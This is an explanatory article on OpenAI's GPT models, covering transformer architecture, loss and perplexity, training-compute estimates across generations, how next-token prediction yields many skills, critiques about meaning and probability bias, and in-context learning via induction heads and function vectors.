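# General-purpose language models and the jump in ability from GPT-3 to GPT-4

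## The GPT models and how they are built

GPT, short for generative pre-trained transformer, is a series of large language models that the American company OpenAI began in 2018. A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with adjustable numbers, that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. People use the later GPT models, mostly through OpenAI's chat program ChatGPT, to draft letters, write and fix software, translate, and answer questions in law, medicine and mathematics.

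Older language software was usually built for one job, such as translation or spam filtering, and each program had its own design and training examples. A GPT model does many jobs with the same network, and only the user's text changes between them. The models also improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts GPT-4 in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated American bar exam and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the bottom tenth.

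### From text to a probability for every token

Before a GPT model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list, usually a word or part of a word. To make the list, engineers start with single bytes (the units in which computers store text) and repeatedly merge the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token, until the list is as long as they want. GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a list of 50,257 tokens. The single bytes stay on the list, so the tokenizer can encode any text, including Welsh, Python code and chess notation.

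The next steps are easiest to follow in GPT-3, because OpenAI published its dimensions. Given the unfinished sentence *The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too*, the network replaces each token with a vector of 12,288 numbers and adds numbers that mark the token's position. The vectors then pass through 96 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. With *q*, *k* and *v* for query, key and value, and *d* for the length of a key, the information that arrives at position *i* is

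$$\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

In the example, the position of *it* might put a heavy weight on *trophy*, and from then on the vector at *it* carries some information about the trophy. GPT-3 runs 96 such operations in parallel in every layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. A position can't use information from later positions, because those hold the tokens that the network has to predict during training.

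The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix (a grid of numbers) that makes it four times as long, pushes the negative entries towards zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings it back to 12,288 numbers. The layer adds the results of both parts to the vector it received instead of replacing it, so information from early layers can reach the last layer.

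After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into one score for each of the 50,257 tokens and converts the scores into probabilities. Here *big* should get a high probability and *suitcase* a low one. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the calculation again. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds.

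This design is the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for translation. Nearly all of its adjustable numbers, called parameters, are entries in the matrices. For vectors of length *D*, each layer needs about 4*D*² parameters for attention and 8*D*² for the feed-forward part. GPT-3 has *D* = 12,288 and 96 layers, which gives 1.8 billion parameters per layer and 174 billion across all layers. The table that turns tokens into vectors accounts for most of the difference from the official total of 175 billion. None of these parameters is reserved for a particular task such as translation or arithmetic.

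### Loss and perplexity

Suppose a text runs *The capital of France is Paris* and a model has the first five words as input. If it gives the token *Paris* a probability of 0.5, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would be 0.11, and at 0.01 it would be 4.6. A model's loss is the average of this quantity over a large number of tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{true token}_i \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

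Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, is easier to picture than the loss itself. If a model gives the true token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.125 in another, its average loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had spread its probability evenly over four tokens each time. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over all the tokens in GPT-3's list has a loss of 10.8 and a perplexity of about 50,000.

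The differences in loss between good models look tiny. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports losses on OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of the training data for this purpose. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability the models gave the true next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

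Such figures are comparable only between models that use the same test text and the same tokenizer, since a tokenizer with longer tokens leaves fewer but harder predictions. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted a concern that OpenAI's series might not correct for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4. Microsoft could compare its model MAI-2 Base, which had a loss of 0.819, with OpenAI's models because it had the same tokenizer and OpenAI lent it the test set. The loss cannot fall to zero, because most sentences could continue in more than one way, and nobody knows how much of the remaining loss comes from that. Pachocki also pointed out that a model becomes far more capable when it writes out its reasoning before answering, with no change in its loss.

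### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining starts with a network with random parameters and a very large body of text. It computes the loss on one batch of text at a time, and after each batch it shifts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may well follow a question with more questions.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training, chiefly on people's judgements of the model's answers and on problems whose answers a program can check. It turns a base model into an assistant that answers questions. Since 2024 OpenAI has also used it to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

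### The generations from 2018 to 2026

Three figures describe the scale of a pretraining run: the number of parameters, the number of tokens in the training text, and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Compute can be estimated from the other two, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, therefore took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's figure is 3.14 × 10²³.

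OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a transformer-style model, that its training data included public internet text and licensed material, and that it was trained on human feedback after pretraining. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and how it assembled the dataset, citing competition and safety. GPT-4 accepts images and text in any order and replies in text. In one demonstration, it explained what was funny about a photograph of a smartphone with a bulky monitor plug in its charging port. OpenAI did not disclose how images enter the network.

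Later releases have followed the same policy. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions "diverse datasets" and reinforcement learning (training by reward) but gives no figures for model size, data or compute. The numbers for recent models therefore come from people outside OpenAI.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run, and labels the figure low-precision. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most about 312 trillion operations a second, so that many chips could do at most about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days. Epoch AI's estimate is a third of this theoretical maximum, which is a normal rate for a large run.

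GPT-4.5's training compute is harder to estimate. The same Epoch AI list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently worked back from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested that method on models of known compute, it missed the true value by a factor of 2.2 on average. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 of the newer H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. If an H100 counts as three A100s, as Transformer counts it, and efficiency was the same as for GPT-4, that comes to between 1 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The higher range is more reliable, since it starts from evidence about the hardware.

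GPT-5 broke the pattern of ever larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got better results for its money by extending the post-training of a smaller model. The only clue to GPT-6 Astra's training compute is its hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPU chips. The compute can't be calculated from that number without the length of the run.

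| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | Not stated; about 7,000 books | About 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | Not stated; 40 gigabytes of web text | About 10²¹ (outside estimate, implied by Transformer) |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
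| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (outside estimate, Epoch AI) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Not published | Not published | 6 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁶ (outside estimates, from Epoch AI's figures) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Not published | Not published | Probably less than GPT-4.5 (outside estimate, Epoch AI) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published; over 100,000 GPUs |
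| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Epoch AI describes the growth up to GPT-4 as roughly a hundredfold with each whole-number version. The table matches this only loosely, with factors of about 12 from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 300 from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and 67 from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

A version number also identifies a model less precisely than it once did. GPT-3 was one design that OpenAI trained in several sizes, and the name usually refers to the largest. GPT-6 is a product family whose members differ widely in price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, which announced a mid-range upgrade, lists the cheapest member, Luna, at a hundredth of Astra's price per token. The amount of text a model can take in at once has also grown, from 2,048 tokens in GPT-3 to a million in GPT-6 Astra, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis.

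According to Pachocki, GPT-2 was arguably the first model that could reliably write a coherent paragraph. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written-out reasoning. OpenAI kept the same core procedure throughout, next-token prediction with a transformer, but increased the scale and improved the methods. It did not build a separate component for each ability. Why does a network that learns to predict text come to do so many different things, and why did each generation do them better than the last?

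## How predicting text teaches one model many tasks

Pretraining lowers a GPT model's loss on predicting the next token, without specifying any tasks. But ordinary text has many places where predicting that token well requires a particular skill, and a model that lacks the skill has a higher loss there.

### Three passages

One web page in GPT-2's training data contains the words *like they say in French: Je ne suis pas un imbecile [I'm not a fool]*. Suppose the model has the text up to *I'm not a*. Hundreds of words could come next in English, such as *doctor* or *fan*, so a model that ignores the French might give *fool* a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. A model that does a little translation, connecting *imbecile* with *fool*, might give *fool* a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69.

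*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an arithmetic example, *2534 + 7261 =*, which should continue with 9795. A model that can predict only that a four-digit number comes next has 9,000 candidates, and if it spreads its probability evenly over them, its loss for the whole answer is 9.1. Memorizing answers helps little, because there are 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers and most of them never occur in the training text. A model that can add gets the loss close to zero. Because it writes from left to right, it has to work out any carrying before it writes the first digit.

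The third passage is a piece of Python, of the kind that programming tutorials print with the result in a comment:

```
total = 5
bonus = 3
total = total + bonus
bonus = 10
print(total)  # prints
```

The next token is 8. A model that copies the most recent number predicts 10, and a model that looks up the first value of `total` predicts 5. To predict 8, a model has to follow `total` through the third line and ignore the fourth.

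Learning the skills in these examples would lower the loss, but that doesn't mean training will produce them. In easy cases, a shortcut can work nearly as well, such as memorising *2 + 2 = 4* instead of learning to add.

### Tasks as text

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-2, argues that a general system has to take into account the task as well as the input. It has to estimate *p*(output | input, task), rather than the *p*(output | input) that a single-task system estimates. Earlier designs often built the task into the network, for instance with a separate component for each task, but the task can be written as text instead. A translation example then becomes one sequence: the words *translate to french*, an English text, and the same text in French.

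Conventional training would score only the French part of that sequence, while a language model's training scores every token. A model that predicts every token as well as possible also predicts the French as well as possible, so an ideal language model is also an ideal translator. In practice, training may not get close to that ideal. In preliminary experiments on sequences like these, sufficiently large language models did learn several tasks, but much more slowly than with conventional training.

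Web pages rarely label the tasks they contain, but Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would still learn tasks from examples that people write in passing, such as a French quotation followed by *which translates as*. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called these "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks". To collect a wide variety of them, the researchers gathered 8 million pages linked from well-rated posts on the forum site Reddit. They then tested GPT-2 zero-shot, meaning with no further training on any of the tests.

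| Test | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Missing common noun in a children's book, ten options | 93.3% | Earlier record 85.7%, people 96% |
| What an ambiguous pronoun refers to (Winograd schemas) | 70.7% | Earlier record 63.7%, people over 92% |
| Last word of a long passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2% | Earlier record 59.2%, people over 95% |
| Questions about a document (CoQA) | 55 F1 | People 89 F1 |
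| Summaries of news articles | 21.40 ROUGE | Three random sentences 20.98, best system 32.75 |
| French to English | 11.5 BLEU | Best system trained without paired texts 33.5 |
| English to French | 5 BLEU | Slightly worse than replacing each word from a word list |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4.1% | Systems with a search step 30 to 50% |

F1, ROUGE and BLEU measure how much a model's wording overlaps with what people wrote, on a scale up to 100. GPT-2 also had a lower loss than any earlier model on seven of eight standard collections of text, even though, unlike the earlier models, it had not trained on those collections.

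The lower half of the table is poor, and Radford and colleagues wrote that zero-shot performance was still far from usable. Even the respectable CoQA score, which matched or beat three of four systems trained on 127,000 question-answer pairs, came partly from shortcuts such as answering a *who* question with any name in the document. Still, some of the weak results support the argument. GPT-2 wrote its summaries when the researchers put *TL;DR:* ("too long; didn't read") after the article, as people do online. Without those characters the score dropped by 6.4 points, so the model had connected them with summarising. It translated some French although the researchers had tried to filter out every page not in English. About 10 megabytes of French had slipped through, some 500 times less than translation researchers normally used. (For translation and factual questions the prompt also contained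 a few worked examples.)

To check whether GPT-2 had seen the test questions in training, the researchers looked for eight-word sequences that the tests shared with the training text. When they excluded every LAMBADA passage with such an overlap, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. Model size mattered far more. The smallest of their four models, with 117 million parameters, answered no more than 1% of the factual questions correctly, about the same as always giving the most common answer to each type of question.

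### Prediction as compression

The GPT-2 argument covers tasks that someone has demonstrated in text. An older, broader argument comes from information theory, where predicting data well and compressing it well are the same problem. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this by encoding the letters AIXI with arithmetic coding. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a slice as wide as its probability. A has a probability of 0.45 and gets the slice from 0 to 0.45. The coder then divides that slice for the second letter. The letter I has a probability of 0.6 after A and gets the slice from 0.09 to 0.36. After four letters, the coder writes down the shortest binary fraction that identifies the remaining slice, 0101010. This takes 7 bits, compared with 32 bits at one byte per letter. A receiver with the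 same model can draw the same slices and recover the letters.

The width of the final slice is the product of the probabilities, so the length of the code is within a bit or two of the training loss summed over the text and converted from natural logarithms to bits. Reducing the loss by 0.1 saves 0.14 bits per token, and minimising the loss in training also minimises the size of a compressed file.

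Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried this with Chinchilla, the company's 70-billion-parameter language model. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common compression program gzip. It also compressed small greyscale image patches to 48.0% and recorded speech to 21.0%, better than the specialised formats PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%). The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%, but the ranking is the same. Chinchilla had trained almost entirely on text, so it must have picked up the regularities of images and sound from the few kilobytes it was given. A small transformer trained only on Wikipedia made the image and sound files larger. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), large language models are now by far the most effective text compressors.

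The equivalence between prediction and compression holds for every predictor, good or bad, so it is not itself evidence of intelligence. Nobody thinks gzip understands anything, yet Delétang and colleagues used it as a predictor to generate images, though the results were noisy. A large model is also not a compact summary of its data. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, which is 140 times the size of each test file and leaves plenty of room for memorised text. Still, people have long associated compression with intelligence. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the use of text compression as a test of intelligence back to 1999, and the Hutter Prize has paid for better compression of Wikipedia since 2006.

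The link between prediction and compression does establish that the training objective can keep rewarding new skills up to a high level of ability. In theory there is an ideal predictor, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, that mixes the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Its code for any data is longer than the code from a given program by at most the length of that program. If an addition routine is 1,000 bits long, the ideal predictor loses at most 1,000 bits once, while the routine saves about 13 bits on every four-digit answer. After 80 sums, the savings exceed the loss. The same holds for any regularity that a program can capture. However, no computer can run this predictor, and a transformer has no such guarantee. The theory can't be used to predict which skills a real network will learn, or when. Pachocki of OpenAI describes pretraining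 as training a compressor, but concedes that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Which skills come first

Michaud and colleagues suppose that predicting text breaks down into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. They propose that networks learn these quanta in order, starting with those that lower the average loss most.

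How much a skill lowers the average loss depends on how often it is useful and how much it helps each time. If four-digit addition reduces the loss by 9.1 on every sum, but a sum appears only once in a million tokens, learning addition lowers the average loss by about 0.000009. A grammar rule that reduces the loss by only 0.1, but on every tenth token, lowers the average by 0.01, about a thousand times as much. The network should therefore learn the grammar rule long before addition.

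The last assumption is that the usefulness of skills follows a power law, with the *k*-th skill needed in proportion to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If each skill saves the same amount whenever it applies, a network with the first *n* skills still has an avoidable loss of

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If every skill also takes the same number of parameters, then *n* grows in proportion to the size of the network, and the avoidable loss falls smoothly as a power of that size. Researchers observe such smooth curves, and here they arise from many separate jumps.

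To check that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, the hundredth about 630 times rarer than the first. Each input was a row of 600 bits. One of the first 500 was switched on to identify the subtask, and the last 100 were random. For each subtask, the network had to discover which three of the random bits mattered and determine whether their sum was odd or even. The loss on any one subtask stayed flat for a while and then fell steeply, early for common subtasks and late for rare ones. The average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, close to the predicted curve.

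Others have since repeated the experiment with variations. In one version, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), the drop in total loss was 22.6 times as drawn out as the drop on a typical subtask. The exact numbers fit the quanta account less well. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) measured exponents between those of the quanta account and those of a rival "Domino" model, in which each skill can be learned only after the one before it.

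The evidence from real language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens across Pythia, a family of openly available models of different sizes. The loss dropped sharply at one size for a few tokens, but for most it improved at several. Most tokens may depend on many quanta, or there may be no quanta and learning is gradual throughout. The researchers said the assumption that learning comes in separate units was probably their riskiest. They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions into groups that seemed to use the same parts of the network, and found some recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08.

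The claim that models learn common skills first is better supported than the claim that skills come in indivisible units. GPT-2's results are consistent with the first claim. OpenAI reported that about half of its samples on heavily covered topics such as Brexit were reasonable, and that it could do badly on highly technical topics.

### Whether text alone can carry meaning

So far, a skill has meant whatever lowers the loss. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, object that this leaves out meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, and understanding as recovering that intention from the expression. Intentions usually concern things outside language. They argue that a system trained only on linguistic form never encounters these intentions, so it cannot learn how expressions relate to them.

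Bender and Koller illustrate this with a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the messages of the two English speakers there so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It can handle small talk, and when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can get by with a stock compliment. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't connect *sticks* or *bear* to anything and has no useful reply. When they gave GPT-2 her request, it continued, "You're not going to get away with this!"

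One kind of reply disputes the definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill, as summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), hold that meaning lies in how a system's internal states relate to one another, and that a model can learn much of this from text. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that the answer depends on the theory of meaning. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. A language model has a better claim to sense than to reference.

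Another reply is that human text is more than empty marks. People wrote it while dealing with the world, as *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out, and their dealings shaped which words go together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews some evidence for this, from studies that mapped language models' word vectors onto image models' vectors closely enough to retrieve the right visual concept from a word's vector. These results show that the two kinds of model arrange concepts in similar ways, but the similarity doesn't put the language model in contact with the things its words refer to.

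The most exact version of the objection is recent. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, write *M* for the intended meaning, *U* for the utterance and *C* for the context, and split up the uncertainty (entropy, *H*) that remains once a listener has the words:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first term on the right, usually small, is the ambiguity that remains even in context. The second is the ambiguity that only context can resolve. They prove that the sum limits how often any system can recover the meaning from the utterance alone, however much text it has trained on. Their example, from Wittgenstein, is a builder who shouts "Slab!" to get a co-worker to bring one. If the shout could equally well mean four things, someone who had only the word could be right at most a quarter of the time.

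That limit is real, but it also applies to people, and it does not affect most of the tasks in this section. A prompt can supply context such as earlier conversation, and a sum needs no context beyond the digits. Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on Java programs with no sample inputs or outputs, but web pages often show a program next to its result, as in the Python passage above. The objection is strongest when the missing information is in the speaker's surroundings. It is also hard to test on current models because few learn from text alone. GPT-4 takes in images, and Cheng and Cotterell note that training on human judgements adds information about successful communication that raw text lacks.

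### The pull of likely text

A second objection accepts that the models acquire skills and asks how good those skills are. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system shaped by next-token prediction should lean towards probable text even where probability is irrelevant. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

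When a model decodes a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the first factor should determine the answer. If the model has learned that factor imperfectly, several outputs remain possible, and the second factor biases the answer towards outputs that are common in general.

The paper *Embers of Autoregression* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks. One was decoding a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places, which people use online to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. GPT-4 also did worse on rarer versions of a task. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong with 7/5 and 31. With a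 12-place shift, which is far less common online, it decoded the message *Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning* as *Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet*.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that unlikely cases are harder for the models, not that the models can't do these tasks, and they mostly used plain prompts that asked for the answer directly. Their result still qualifies the argument from the three passages. A perfect predictor would have learned the cipher as a procedure that works for any shift and any message. GPT-4's ability was less consistent, and it did best on the kinds of cases that were most common in its training text.

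Training for reasoning has partly fixed this. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* On rare versions of tasks, o1 did far better than its predecessors. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, almost the same as from the first letters. But its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. When the researchers made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with *i*, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also tended to write out more reasoning before giving an improbable answer.

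*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found a similar pattern when models restored scrambled expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They recovered exactly 30.2% of the frequent expressions, 19.5% of the moderately frequent ones and 9.9% of the rare ones. Models are also most likely to have memorised the frequent expressions, so this test can't separate a bias towards likely output from familiarity. The cipher tests separate the two better because they keep the procedure fixed and vary only the message. For such tasks, McCoy and colleagues suggested adding a component that makes no probabilistic judgements, such as one that runs Python code.

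## How a model picks up a task from its prompt

After pretraining, a base model has many skills but only one way of using them, which is to continue a text. To get a translation, a user has to write a text that would plausibly continue with the translation, for example:

```
sea = mer
bread = pain
window =
```

The most likely next word is *fenêtre*. If the user replaces the three lines with sums, the same network does arithmetic with no change to its parameters. This ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Before GPT-3, the usual method was fine-tuning, or further training on thousands of examples of one task. Each task needs its own dataset and, because fine-tuning changes the parameters, its own version of the model.

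### The GPT-3 experiments

GPT-2 could pick up some tasks from its prompt, but it did most of them badly. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether this ability would improve with size. They trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on the same amount of text, and compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction but no examples, and a one-shot prompt adds one worked example. A few-shot prompt has as many examples as the model can take in at once, usually 10 to 100.

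The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the eight model sizes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on two-digit addition.

| Parameters | Trivia, no examples | Trivia, 64 examples | Addition, no examples | Addition, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 32.1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 38.7 | 51.6 | 2.5 | 11.9 |
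| 13 billion | 41.8 | 57.5 | 15.4 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 71.2 | 76.9 | 100 |

Larger models generally gained more from the examples, but the largest did not always gain the most. On trivia, the examples added 3 points for the smallest model and 16 for the 13-billion-parameter model, but only 7 for the largest, which already did well without them. Across 42 tests, average few-shot accuracy rose faster with size than average zero-shot accuracy. Brown and colleagues thought this might mean that larger models are better at in-context learning, though they warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure.

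The examples for a trivia question don't contain its answer, so perhaps they help by showing what an answer should look like. They helped more on two other sets of factual questions, raising GPT-3's score from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions and from 14.6% to 29.9% on Natural Questions, where GPT-2 had scored 4.1%. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because the style of these questions or answers was unlike most of the training text.

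The effect is easiest to see on LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word. The passage alone doesn't show that the answer is a single word, so the model also gives some probability to longer continuations. When the researchers put a blank at the end of each passage and included several solved examples, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. With only one example, accuracy was 72.5%, lower than with none. The smallest model's accuracy dropped from 42.7% to 22.0% even with several examples.

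In few-shot arithmetic, GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right. Its accuracy fell to 25–26% with four digits and 9–10% with five. Memorised answers can't explain much of its three-digit accuracy. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and 2,000 of the subtractions. They found 17 of the additions and two of the subtractions. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, which looks more like an error in calculation than in recall.

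The researchers scrambled words to create tasks that were unlikely to occur in the training text. In one task, GPT-3 had to recover *succession* from *s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n*. It solved 8.3% of these with no examples, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. This is hard for a model that receives words as multi-letter tokens, and no size of GPT-3 could reverse the letters of a word. Examples also hardly helped on some ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, where GPT-3 stayed near chance.

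Brown and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-3 learned from the prompt how to unscramble words, or had learned this in pretraining and the prompt only activated it. They thought the answer might vary from task to task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate in pretraining, since a few dozen word pairs aren't enough to learn French from, but it seemed more likely to have learned unscrambling from the prompt.

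### Induction heads

Examples in a prompt help only if the network can find the relevant ones and use them. Attention can do this, and the simplest case is a repeated sequence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, uses the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token. The best guess for the next token is C, because C followed B the first time.

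| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Token before it | none | A | B | C | A |

Two attention heads in different layers can do this together. (A head is one of the parallel attention operations in a layer.) In the earlier layer, a previous-token head puts its weight on the position just before the current one and copies information about that token into the current position's vector. In effect, this adds the bottom row of the table to the vectors, so the vector at position 3 now contains both C and the fact that B came before it.

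In the later layer, the induction head computes its query at position 5 from the token there, B, and its keys from the bottom row. The query matches the key at position 3, the only position with B before it, so most of the attention weight goes there. The value at position 3 carries the token C, so the head's output raises the score of C as the next token.

This works for any pair of tokens, even two that never occurred together in training. It normally takes at least two layers, because the induction head needs the output of the previous-token head.

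Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, studied 34 transformers during training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. A difference of 0.4 means that the probability of the true token is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Single-layer models developed no induction heads and hardly any in-context learning.

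The models' mistakes changed too. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing the repeated name *Dursley*. But they became worse at predicting *Potter* in the first *Mrs Potter*, because *Dursley* had followed *Mrs* both times before.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include some of the key before it:

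$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. With this change an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Single-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. In another experiment, the researchers switched off individual heads in small trained models and found that almost all the in-context learning in attention-only models came from induction heads.

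The evidence for large models was weaker, because Olsson and colleagues did no such switching-off experiments on them and other useful mechanisms could have formed at the same time. However, in a model with 13 billion parameters they found induction heads that did more than copy. One of them put weight on the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as *June grape: 1* and *purple frog: 2*, where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. When the number came next, this head put about 65% of its weight on earlier lines of the same type. Heads like these find earlier cases that are similar rather than identical, which is closer to what a few-shot prompt requires.

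Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would delay it about fourfold. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the switching-off experiment on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

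### Function vectors

Copying can't be the whole explanation, because *fenêtre* doesn't occur in the French prompt. The network needs some internal record that the task is translation into French.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for such a record in several open models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For a task such as giving a word's opposite, they ran the model on many few-shot prompts and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples so they no longer demonstrated the task. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the original prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

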